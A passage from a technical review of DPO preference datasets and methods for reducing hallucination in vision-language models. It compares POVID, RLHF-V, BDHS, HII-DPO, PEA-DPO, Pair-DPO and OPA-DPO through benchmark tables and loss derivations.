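The source of the chosen answers made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B is weaker than the model being trained, yet training on its answers led to a LLaVA-Bench score of 88.64, against 86.77 for GPT-4V's. That gap is no larger than the one between the untrained model's two scores, so it is safest to treat the two sources as equally good. Either way, the model didn't need answers from a stronger model. The text-only judge scored the model trained on GPT-4V's answers higher (3.30 against 3.03), but this advantage disappeared when the judge was also given the image. This fits the earlier suspicion that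 text-only GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4V's.

However, the weaker LLaVA answers were good enough only after GPT-4V had ranked them above the others for the same question. They therefore probably belong to questions that LLaVA-1.5 finds easy. GPT-4V's chosen answers belong to different questions, which might be harder. LLaVA-1.5's answers may also be closer to what LLaVA-1.6 would write. Amirloo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the ranking, and suggest that easily collected feedback, such as users' thumbs up, could replace it.

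*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead finds that, for text-only models, the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected answers matters much less. Both results can hold if quality matters only up to a point. Amirloo and colleagues never used bad chosen answers, so their experiment can't show what effect those would have had.

### Obvious errors and very small sets

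The evidence that training on easily spotted errors produces worse models comes from two side experiments, for which the paper gives no scores. In one, a less capable language model wrote the errors. In the other, Amirloo and colleagues added obvious clues to the rejected answers, such as a sentence stating that the response is factually incorrect.

If a sentence in the rejected response gives it away, the model can separate the pair just by making that sentence very improbable. DPO then gives the pair almost no weight, so the pair does little to teach the model to check the image.

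Amirloo and colleagues also evaluated seven checkpoints between 100 and 5,000 examples, using corrupted VLFeedback pairs. They report that the corrupted pairs did better than the other sets on LLaVA-Bench and on the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, and that POVID had the best recall. They plotted these results as curves without publishing the values, and did not say how many pairs are enough. They tested no more than 5,000 examples, so larger corrupted sets could still bring further gains.

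### Reward models that learned to spot the edits

If a reward model trained on one set of pairs has learned to judge accuracy, it should also score the better answers higher in another set. Amirloo and colleagues tested this with held-out pairs. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on InternVL2-8B, a newer VLM. The table shows how often each reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one.

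| Training set | Base model | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| POVID | InternVL2-8B | 100% | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| RLHF-V | InternVL2-8B | 75.0% | 87.0% | 67.5% |
| VLFeedback | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| VLFeedback | InternVL2-8B | 89.5% | 69.0% | 87.1% |

That reward model's 12% accuracy on POVID is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the models learned to tell original answers from edited ones. The edited answer is the rejected one in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V, so a model that learned this distinction from one set would be systematically wrong on the other.

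Length accounts for part of this. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs but only 31.5% of POVID's. A reward model that simply preferred longer answers would therefore be right on about 32% of POVID's pairs. The one trained on RLHF-V was right on only 12%, so it must have learned other signs of editing as well.

InternVL2-8B did much better than LLaVA-1.5-7B on what RLHF-V's pairs teach, so a stronger base model seems to help. But Li, Wen and colleagues trained and tested reward models with the images removed, and these got 99.5% of POVID's pairs right, 85.5% of RLHF-V's and 85.4% of VLFeedback's. Each score was less than 2 points below that of the models that had the images. Balancing the lengths of the answers in the tests lowered the text-only accuracy only slightly. In one POVID example, GPT-4V's errors add descriptive details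 that the question did not ask for, and a reward model can learn to penalise such details without using the image. A model may therefore find a pattern in the text even when a person can't spot the error from the text alone.

DPO trains on the same kind of comparison as a reward model and can take the same shortcuts. Training on POVID evidently taught the model something useful too, since recall went up. But when Amirloo and colleagues used the POVID reward model to train LLaVA 1.6-7B with reinforcement learning, the model's answers collapsed. A VLM writing its own answers doesn't produce GPT-4V's edits, so a reward model that mainly recognises those edits provides little useful feedback. Reinforcement learning with the VLFeedback reward model was stable but did not reliably beat ordinary DPO.

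The number of examples had almost no effect on how well a reward model transferred. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, the reward model's average accuracy on the other two sets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. VLFeedback has up to six pairs per instruction, so the reduced set had up to 18,000 pairs. That is about as many as POVID has, but the reduced set still transferred far better.

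Changing the weight of the pairs did more. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and multiplied each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the loss of the text-only model on that pair and $\mathcal{L}$ that of the model with the image. If the losses are 0.9 and 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.75. If the text gives the answer away and the losses are 0.02 and 0.18, the weight is 0.1. Across the six combinations of training and test sets, the average transfer accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% without a single new label.

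InternVL2-8B also generated 64 answers to each benchmark question, and the reward models selected the best. With the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.26 to 3.55, but MM-Vet fell from 43.4 to 39.9. DPO on RLHF-V produced the same trade-off in the Apple study, which used a different model and changed its weights. The VLFeedback reward model raised MMHal-Bench to 3.70 and MM-Vet to 49.0.

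### Judging fresh answers during training

For online DPO, Amirloo and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6-34B to pick the better of two new answers to each question from POVID and RLHF-V. They repeated the POVID run with LLaVA 1.6-7B as the annotator, which comes close to having the model judge its own answers.

| Questions from | Answers and labels | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge with image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
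|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Published pairs | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| POVID | Fresh answers, 34B annotator | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45 |
| POVID | Fresh answers, 7B annotator | 86.54 | 2.72 | 81.55 | 40.73 | 67.40 |
| RLHF-V | Published pairs | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V | Fresh answers, 34B annotator | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13 |

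When the 34B model judged new answers to RLHF-V's questions, the resulting pairs gave the same MMHal-Bench score as the human corrections and a LLaVA-Bench score 9 points higher. The questions and images were identical, so RLHF-V's damage to helpfulness must come mainly from the answers in its pairs. RLAIF-V also found that human-corrected text did worse than the model's own answers. In both experiments the labels changed along with the answers, so this result is not evidence that the 34B model judges better than people.

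On POVID's questions, however, the gains in POPE and recall disappeared without the written errors, perhaps because two fresh answers often contain the same hallucination or none. Amirloo and colleagues then drew half of the training examples from the published pairs and half from fresh answers. This mixture kept POPE at 88.03 and recall at 74.53 and still reached 82.75 on LLaVA-Bench. On RLHF-V, mixing in the published pairs brought no clear benefit over fresh answers alone.

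Training on the weak annotator's labels left MMHal-Bench at the untrained model's level and lowered MM-Vet by 3 points. Yet the same annotator had picked the right answer in 93% of POVID's held-out pairs, 82% of RLHF-V's and 79% of VLFeedback's, compared with 99%, 94% and 91% for the 34B annotator. Accuracy on published pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well an annotator will label a model's own samples, which probably differ less from each other. The task may also have been too hard in this form, since RLAIF-V got useful labels from the even weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B by asking about one claim at a time.

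Online training also needs more labels. The annotator makes 51,000 to 119,000 judgements over three to seven passes through POVID's 17,000 questions.

### The same sets on newer models

VLMs released after LLaVA 1.6 (January 2024) make fewer of the errors that these sets target. *VaPR* (2025), covered later, compares its own pairs with POVID's on both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. In the most recent equal-size comparison, *NOBODY Was There* (2026), Madinei, Wen and Eckstein trained Qwen3.5-9B on random samples from nine public preference sets, including RLHF-V, POVID, VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. They matched each sample to the size of their own set, 5,844 pairs.

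The study focused on a common error in which VLMs describe a scene without people as something a person is doing. For example, a model may describe objects on a kitchen counter as someone preparing a meal. Before preference training, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a person in 64.8% of its captions for such images, compared with 12.5% of human captions. Training on any of the nine public sets changed this rate by no more than 5 percentage points. After training on RLHF-V, it rose to 69.0%.

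Madinei and colleagues' own pairs lowered it to 10.1%. Eight VLMs each wrote two captions for every photo without people, one normally and one with an instruction not to mention anyone, then judged their own two captions in both orders. Only pairs that got the same verdict in both orders went into the set. The set also includes photos with people, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore them. Madinei and colleagues balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected captions, because otherwise captions grew by up to 44%.

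The test covers only one-sentence captions and a single fault, and Madinei and colleagues chose the training settings for their own data, so it doesn't show that the older sets have stopped reducing hallucination in general. But when a larger Qwen model compared captions from before and after training, it chose the untrained model's captions more often for all nine public sets. RLHF-V did worst, winning only 7.7% of the consistent verdicts, and training on it cut the average caption from 27 words to 15. That matches the drop in recall on LLaVA 1.6. The shortening is still odd, because the chosen answers in RLHF-V are usually the longer ones, so the model can't simply have learned that shorter is better.

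The new pairs also worked on VLMs that hadn't helped write them, so correcting an error this specific didn't require on-policy answers. Across 14 such models, the share of captions that mentioned a person who wasn't in the image fell from 46.4% to 10.4%, about the same relative drop as for the eight models that wrote the pairs.

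## Rejected answers made by hiding or changing the image

Most of the rejected answers described so far came from another model, which either wrote a worse answer or put errors into a good one. The VLM being trained can produce them with fewer resources. If it has to describe an image that is mostly obscured, its language model fills the gaps with whatever usually appears in such a scene. VLMs make the same kind of mistake with clear images, so these guesses are useful examples of what to avoid. Other methods build pairs from two images instead of two answers, so that the text alone doesn't show which half of the pair is better.

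### From a hidden image to a wrong answer

Amirloo and colleagues propose Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), which takes the chosen answers from the SFT data and has the model write the rejected ones in four steps.

1. Hide most of the image. The vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. BDHS draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each vector and blocks the model's access to it if the number is below 0.99. Of 2,880 vectors, about 29 would stay visible.
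2. Branch off from the reference answer. BDHS cuts each sentence at a random point, keeps the first part and has the model write a new ending.
3. Return to the reference. The model writes each ending after the correct version of all earlier sentences, so one error doesn't lead to the next.
4. Check that the answers differ. A small text model compares the meaning of the new answer with that of the reference. If their cosine similarity (at most 1) is above 0.97, BDHS draws a new mask and new cutting points. After five failed attempts, the model writes a whole answer without following the reference.

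If $y_{k,1}$ is the part of sentence $k$ that BDHS keeps, the new ending is a sample

$$\tilde y_{k,2}\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid\tilde v,\,q,\,y_{<k},\,y_{k,1})$$

where $\tilde v$ is the masked image, $q$ the question and $y_{<k}$ the reference text before the sentence. Short answers need an extra rule, because an opening "yes" often gives away the rest. BDHS swaps an opening "yes" or "no" for its opposite half of the time.

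The threshold has to be so high because LLaVA 1.6 encodes images redundantly, so a few visible vectors can still reveal the main objects. In a published example, the model correctly names a parking meter when given the whole image, but names things that aren't there as the mask grows.

BDHS doesn't check whether the model would also make an error with the full image. In this example, the model got the parking meter right with the full image, so the pair teaches it to avoid an error that it makes only when most of the image is hidden.

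### Masked images, noisy images and GPT-4V's errors

POVID's second training stage uses a noisy image instead of a masked one. POVID adds random noise to the image in 500 small steps, then has the model predict each token of the answer from the noisy image and the correct text so far. Because each prediction follows the correct text rather than the model's own earlier predictions, the model can replace half of a compound noun and leave the other half. Amirloo and colleagues found that this often produced nonsense, and that it was hard to choose one noise level that suited every image.

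The comparison used the same 5,000 questions from POVID, and the same chosen answers, for every method. Where the table lists two kinds of rejected answer, each contributes half of the loss.

| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge with image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V's errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
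| BDHS | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
| BDHS, new answers during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 | 74.09 |
| GPT-4V's errors and POVID's noisy-image answers | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 41.28 | 69.39 |
| GPT-4V's errors and BDHS with noisy images | 88.58 | 2.45 | 84.36 | 43.95 | 75.05 |
| GPT-4V's errors and BDHS | 88.56 | 2.72 | 85.35 | 43.26 | 75.05 |

Training with BDHS's rejected answers gave scores more than 4 points higher than training with GPT-4V's errors on LLaVA-Bench, and almost 4 points higher on recall. The gap on POPE is too small to matter. On MMHal-Bench, however, the model trained with BDHS scored about the same as the untrained model. The trained model gives fuller answers and mentions more of what is in the picture, but these results don't show that it makes up less when it answers open questions. Writing new rejected answers during training raised the MMHal-Bench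 score to 2.99, which is encouraging, but the result is uncertain because the benchmark has 96 questions.

BDHS did not keep its LLaVA-Bench advantage when Amirloo and colleagues applied it to other data, 5,000 VLFeedback questions with highly ranked chosen answers. It scored 86.68, against 88.64 with GPT-4's errors. Recall was again higher (72.43 against 70.13) and the MMHal-Bench score again lower (2.87 against 3.01). The safest conclusion is that a model's own guesses can replace written errors with little loss of helpfulness, but possibly with worse results on hallucination.

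POVID's noisy-image answers lowered seven of the eight scores that Amirloo and colleagues measured, although Zhou and colleagues had found them helpful on LLaVA-1.5. Noise alone can't explain the drop, because when BDHS used noisy images and wrote whole sentence endings, it scored 4 points higher on LLaVA-Bench and almost 6 points higher on recall. However, the model tends to comment on how blurry a noisy image is, and a preference pair containing such a comment teaches it little about objects.

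### Chosen answers without a reference

Three other methods from 2024 also get rejected answers from damaged images. SeVa uses about 8,000 preference pairs, STIC about 6,000 and BPO about 180,000.

SeVa pairs the model's answer to the original image with its answer to an altered version of the same image. STIC has the model describe an image after a careful prompt for the chosen answer, and uses a corrupted image or a misleading prompt for the rejected one. Neither needs a reference answer for these pairs. BPO takes its chosen answers from existing datasets, and adds rejected answers with errors written by a text model to those from weakened images. (A later experiment gets more out of BPO's pairs by changing their weights.)

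The dataset sizes don't show how many pairs the approach needs, because the source of the chosen answers changes too. When the model writes both answers, the chosen one can contain a hallucination that the model produces even when it is given the unaltered image. DPO then doesn't train the model to avoid that hallucination and may reinforce it. An accurate reference answer can correct such an error.

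Amirloo and colleagues list STIC's published scores for LLaVA 1.6-7B, 79.2 on LLaVA-Bench and 45.0 on MM-Vet, beside their own results for BDHS. The scores come from different test setups, and STIC later fine-tunes the model on some existing SFT data, so comparing them doesn't show which way of making pairs is better.

### Learning a pair without looking

Damaged images help to produce the rejected answer, but ordinary DPO still compares two texts about one image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show why a model can learn such a pair without using the image. For an image $v$ and a question $q$, its preference for the chosen answer has two parts:

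$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,q)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{from the text}}+\underbrace{\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)}_{\text{from the image}},\qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}$$

The quantity $\ell(y)$ measures how much the image raises the probability of an answer. Suppose the image raises the log-probability of both answers by 4, so the image part is zero, and the text part starts at 2. Training can lift the text part to 12 by making the rejected wording improbable for every image. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin then rises from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, while the image part stays at zero.

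This fits the earlier finding that reward models without access to the images could tell the preferred answer from the rejected one in almost all of POVID's pairs. Feng and colleagues looked for the same problem inside LLaVA. They took 200 images, removed the most relevant content from a copy of each, and compared the model's internal representations of the two versions. The representations largely overlapped, both in the original model and after ordinary DPO. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *V-DPO* that before preference training, LLaVA-style models separated accurate from hallucinated answers in much the same way with or without the image.

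Their remedy, V-DPO, builds extra weight for the image into the training target:

$$\hat\pi(y\mid v,q)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=2$, an answer that the image makes 4 times as probable is treated as 16 times as probable, before the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Xie and colleagues applied V-DPO to RLHF-V's human corrections and to their own synthetic set, for which VLMs, text models and the image generator Stable Diffusion altered pictures automatically. They report better results than their baselines on several hallucination benchmarks, and conclude that V-DPO learns especially well from pairs with two different images.

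That result supports changing the image, but it doesn't show whether synthetic labels can replace human ones, because the datasets differ in more than their labels. The synthetic set targets unusual scenes and includes image pairs, while RLHF-V contains only pairs of answers.

### One answer and two images

An image-side pair keeps the question and answer fixed and contrasts the original image $v$ with an altered image $v'$:

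$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w;v)-h(y_w;v')]\big)$$

Here $h(y;v)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, written with the image $v$ as an explicit argument. If training raises the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the two terms rise equally and the loss doesn't change, so the model has to respond to the difference between the images to reduce the loss.

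The formula looks like DPO, but Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that it doesn't follow from the same derivation. In ordinary DPO, the uncomputable term $Z$ drops out because both answers belong to one input. With two images, the full difference in reward is

$$\beta\,[h(y_w;v)-h(y_w;v')]+\beta\,[\log Z(v,q)-\log Z(v',q)]$$

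and the image-side loss simply leaves out the second part. It can still train a model to tell images apart, but the usual interpretation of DPO as fitting preference probabilities no longer applies.

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more practical objection. If a picture of a kitchen is altered to remove only the sink, most of the original description is still true, but the loss makes the whole description less probable for the altered picture. Yang and colleagues expect this to make models terse and reluctant to mention uncertain details.

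Liu and colleagues' method, SymMPO, avoids both problems by giving each image its own good answer. It finds a similar image for each of 21,400 image-question pairs, then uses the chosen answer for one image as the rejected answer for the other. Each comparison is between two answers for the same image, so $Z$ cancels. The swapped answers also make good hard negatives, since similar images have similar descriptions. An additional loss keeps the two preference gaps about equal.

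### Removing what the model expects to see

HII-DPO also uses the same image for both answers in a pair, but with an object masked out. The object detector GroundingDINO finds objects from COCO's 80 classes, and the method masks each one repeatedly until the detector no longer finds it. The VLM then describes the masked image ten times, and the method keeps the image for training only if at least five descriptions still mention the missing object.

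In one example, the mask covers a dining table at a children's party. LLaVA-1.5-7B still describes the children as gathered around a dining table, because the cake and the waiting children suggest one. HII-DPO is more selective than BDHS because the wrong statement comes from the model's normal view of the picture it has to describe, and has to recur before it counts as a real tendency.

The VLM writes both answers one sentence at a time. The answers are identical up to the sentence where one mentions an object the detector can't find and the other doesn't. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss, so a new loss can't explain the results.

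Yang and colleagues built the pairs from 8,000 Visual Genome images and compared them with SENTINEL, a 2025 method that also contrasts single sentences. The third column of results comes from about 800 masked images in their own separate benchmark.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | Descriptions that mention the removed object | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
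|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 69.2 | 32.6 |
| HII-DPO, random objects masked | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 68.4 | 32.8 |
| HII-DPO, objects the model still mentions | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 68.6 | 33.8 |
| SENTINEL with added image-side pairs | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 67.9 | 32.2 |

Masking random objects did no better than SENTINEL on the two standard hallucination tests. Choosing objects that the model still mentioned after they were masked did help, most of all on masked images like those in training. On the standard tests, HII-DPO's lead over SENTINEL is small. If Object HalBench had its usual 300 images, the difference between SENTINEL's 5.5% and HII-DPO's 4.0% is four or five captions.

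The similarity of the two answers also mattered. The Object HalBench rate was 12.5% when Yang and colleagues contrasted whole answers, compared with 4.0% for single sentences. Using more prompts per image, which gave more pairs from the same pictures, lowered the rate from 7.2% with two prompts to 4.0% with three and 2.9% with four. The ScienceQA score fell by about a point with the fourth prompt, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

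The last row of the table shows the effect of adding image-side pairs to SENTINEL's data, with the masked image as $v'$. This cut hallucination the most but slightly lowered general scores. For example, the score on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, fell from 78.4 to 77.0. The lower general scores fit Yang and colleagues' concern about punishing true statements. The reported results don't include how many real objects the descriptions covered, so shorter descriptions may explain part of the fall in hallucination.

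HII-DPO also worked on newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 2.8%, while the MM-Vet score dropped from 72.0 to 69.8. Before this training, the model mentioned the removed object in 47.0% of its descriptions, but when asked directly, it answered that the object was present in only 3.6% of cases. The model evidently had enough visual information to avoid most of these errors but did not use it when generating descriptions.

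### New pairs or a new loss

PEA-DPO adds image-side pairs to existing text pairs. Feng and colleagues used 22,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, covering 13,000 images. They made 30 copies of each image, each with a random 9% masked, and kept the copy with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original, assuming that its mask covered something important.

They also changed the loss. The version they tested has no reference model, divides log-probabilities by answer length, and stops training on a pair once its margin reaches a target. The image-side loss has a fifth of the weight of the text loss.

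After PEA-DPO training, the share of false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions fell from 7.8% to 1.9%, and the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate fell from 54% to 36%. Coverage of real objects also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%. In the same comparison, RLAIF-V's released model had more false objects (3.0%) but covered more of the real ones (50.4%).

An ablation tests the text and image losses separately, but the table and the accompanying text seem to label the runs in opposite ways. One run with a single loss reached 2.5% false objects and the other 4.2%. The table marks these runs with a minus sign, which normally means that the named loss was removed. If so, the text pairs alone account for most of the improvement, and adding the image pairs lowers the rate only from 2.5% to 1.9%. In the accompanying text, the same labels refer to the loss that was kept. The table's usual meaning is more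 plausible, because ordinary DPO on RLAIF-V's text pairs had already lowered the rate to 3.0%.

A clearer experiment keeps both losses and changes only the rejected images.

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER, false objects | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked 9%, chosen with CLIP | 3.03 | 36% | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 41% | 2.4% | 12.3% |
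| Randomly cropped | 2.69 | 42% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Random blocks masked, 30% | 2.64 | 42% | 2.8% | 14.1% |
| Rotated | 2.47 | 46% | 2.6% | 12.5% |

The images chosen with CLIP did best on all four measures, but a black rectangle came close on MMHal-Bench and cropping came close on AMBER. Feng and colleagues say random blocks did worse because they leave too much of the picture visible, yet the blocks hide more than three times as much of it as the CLIP images do. Testing a random mask that hid 9% of the picture would have shown whether CLIP's choice mattered or only the mask's size.

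PEA-DPO already beat the untrained model with 2,800 examples, and its results kept improving with more data. These results don't show whether text pairs or image pairs were the limiting factor, because both increased together.

### Two real images with opposite answers

Altering an image leaves traces, and a model can learn to recognise the traces instead of the missing content. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, avoid this with Pair-DPO, which contrasts two real images. They use scans of whole pathology slides, which can contain billions of pixels and are hard to edit convincingly. In one example, the question is whether a breast tumour contains necrosis (dead tissue). The pathology reports record it as present in slide $A$ and absent in slide $B$.

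With $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two correct answers, the loss makes each answer more probable on its own slide:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(y_A;A)-h(y_A;B)]\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(y_B;B)-h(y_B;A)]\big)$$

Both slides come from the same hospital source and show the same type of cancer, so neither the usual diagnosis nor the stain colour can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues' objection about $Z$ still applies to each half of the loss.

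Zhang and colleagues compared this with an image-side method that removes relevant parts of the slide, modelled on mDPO, which introduced the image-side loss in 2024. Every training run started from the same SFT model and lasted 2,000 steps. Sensitivity measures how far the model's answer probabilities shift between the two slides. Direction is the share of changed answers that change in the right direction, where chance is 50%. The evidence score combines accuracy with the gain from seeing the slide.

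| Training | Evidence score | Direction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 12.70 | 59.1% | 0.072 |
| More SFT | 12.55 | 60.5% | 0.084 |
| SFT and slides with parts removed | 13.94 | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| SFT and real slide pairs | 15.29 | 65.5% | 0.108 |
| Only slides with parts removed | 13.88 | 57.7% | 0.067 |
| Only real slide pairs | 16.69 | 64.8% | 0.190 |

Extra SFT steps made little difference, so longer training can't explain the gain from real pairs. In the runs without SFT, training on altered slides slightly lowered sensitivity, while training on real pairs more than doubled it. This is good evidence that the choice of image matters within image-side training. The evidence scores are less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

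The paper's headline gain of 15.29% "from image evidence" is the evidence score, not an increase in accuracy. The score is accuracy multiplied by the share of errors made without the slide that seeing the slide removes. On the questions used to calculate it, accuracy rose by 9.6 points, from 57.8% without the slide to 67.4% with it.

Zhang and colleagues found that a tenth of the real pairs raised sensitivity above the level reached by more SFT, and that sensitivity was still rising when they used all the pairs. They also tried Pair-DPO on NaturalBench, which pairs photographs that have opposite answers to the same question. Across eight VLMs, Pair-DPO raised the share of question groups answered entirely correctly by 6 to 14 points over the untrained models. But accuracy on single questions was only 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than after equally long SFT on the same data. Much of the benefit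 may therefore come from the carefully matched questions and answers, which SFT can also use.

### Which methods still need reference answers

Hiding or changing the image removes the need to write a rejected answer, but these methods still need a chosen answer and often a way to check it.

| Method | Source of the chosen answer | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| BDHS | Reference answers from SFT | A small text model that checks that the answers differ |
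| POVID, noisy-image stage | Reference answers from SFT | GPT-4V's errors in the other half of the loss |
| BPO | Reference answers from existing datasets | A text model that writes some errors |
| SeVa | The model's answer to the original image | None for the pairs |
| STIC | The model's answer to a careful prompt | SFT data in a later stage |
| SymMPO | The model's answers, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | Captions from Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
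| HII-DPO | The model's answer to the masked image | An object detector |
| PEA-DPO | RLAIF-V's chosen answers | A 34B judge, and CLIP to select images |
| Pair-DPO | Findings in pathology reports | Records of cancer type and hospital source |

V-DPO doesn't fit one row, because Xie and colleagues trained it on both human corrections and synthetic pairs.

A method that drops reference answers depends more on whatever else it uses to check the answers. HII-DPO's detector can confirm that a sink is missing, but it cannot check a colour, a count or the relation between two people. A pathology report can support finer distinctions, but it describes the whole specimen, and a single slide may not show the reported finding.

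## Corrected answers the model could have written itself: OPA-DPO with 4,800 examples

A reference answer or an expert's correction can be accurate and still be something the VLM would almost never write. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that a VLM learns very little from such answers through DPO. In their view, this is why RLAIF-V, where the model wrote both answers, did better than methods based on corrections, such as RLHF-V. Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), fine-tunes the VLM on the corrections before DPO. A model trained this way on 4,800 examples hallucinated less on two benchmarks than one trained with RLAIF-V on 16,000.

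### Why an improbable correction is hard to learn

The best model under DPO's objective is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. For two answers to the same question, this means

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

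Suppose the reference model gives a corrected answer a log-probability of −60 and one of its own sampled answers −20, a gap of 40. With $\beta=0.1$, each unit of reward difference closes the gap by 10, so the two answers become equally likely only when the reward difference reaches 4.

In DPO, the margin serves as the reward difference. At a margin of 4, the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-4)=0.018$, compared with 0.5 at the start. Halfway there, at a margin of 2, the weight is 0.12, and the sampled answer is still about 485 million times as likely as the correction. The pair therefore has almost no effect on training by the time the model might write the corrected answer.

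A smaller $\beta$ would help, since at 0.05 the two answers become equally likely at a margin of 2. But it also weakens the penalty on drifting from the reference model.

Yang and colleagues go further and say that a strictly off-policy answer can never be learned. That is true only if the answer's probability is exactly zero, which a language model never assigns. They define an answer as on-policy if its reference probability is above a small threshold, but a fixed threshold works poorly for long answers, since even the sampled answer in the example has a probability of only two in a billion. The probability of the changed words matters more. If five changed words account for the whole gap of 40, each has on average a 0.03% chance of appearing where the correction puts it.

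The derivation also treats every answer as a separate item, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across answers. Training on one improbable sentence about a vase can therefore make other, more natural sentences about the vase more likely. In addition, one of the two terms in the DPO gradient lowers the probability of the rejected answer. If the sampled answer's log-probability falls from −20 to −40 and the correction's doesn't change, the margin is 2, and the model has become much less likely to repeat an error it makes, though what it writes instead may also be wrong. Both effects help explain how off-policy sets such as VLFeedback could improve VLMs.

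### From a sampled answer to a DPO pair

OPA-DPO starts from 4,800 random examples in the RLAIF-V dataset and uses their chosen answers as reference answers. It then has four steps.

1. LLaVA-1.5, the model to be trained, answers each question again. Random sampling brings out the mistakes it tends to make.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the question, the new answer and the reference answer. It scores each sentence from 1 to 4, says whether an error comes from misreading the image or from faulty language, and rewrites wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
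3. The VLM trains for two passes on the corrected answers and the reference answers. This is ordinary SFT with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for four passes of DPO. Both the corrected answer and the reference answer serve as chosen answers, with the sampled answer as the rejected one.

One published example uses an image of a man playing a video game in a living room. GPT-4V changes the potted plant in LLaVA's description to a vase with flowers on the mantel. The next sentence already mentioned a vase, so the corrected description mentions it twice. GPT-4V also adds a Christmas tree that LLaVA left out. Yang and colleagues mark parts of GPT-4V's feedback on this image as hallucinated too.

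The DPO step has two additions to the usual loss. One is an image-side loss, with 30% of the pixels masked in the altered image. The other is an anchor, which rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen answer itself, not just its lead over the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)\big)$$

Yang and colleagues also weight the corrected pairs by sentence, which they say concentrates training on the errors. The weights in their appendix would do the opposite, falling from 2.5 for a sentence with no error to 1.0 for one that is totally wrong, though this may be a misprint. Removing the sentence weights for both text and images raised the 7B model's AMBER hallucination rate by only a point.

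The 4,800 examples are questions, and each yields two text pairs and two image pairs, so training uses about 19,000 comparisons. The method also relies on GPT-4V and on the 34B model that had judged RLAIF-V's answers, so having few examples doesn't mean it needs little outside labelling.

### Did 4,800 examples beat 16,000?

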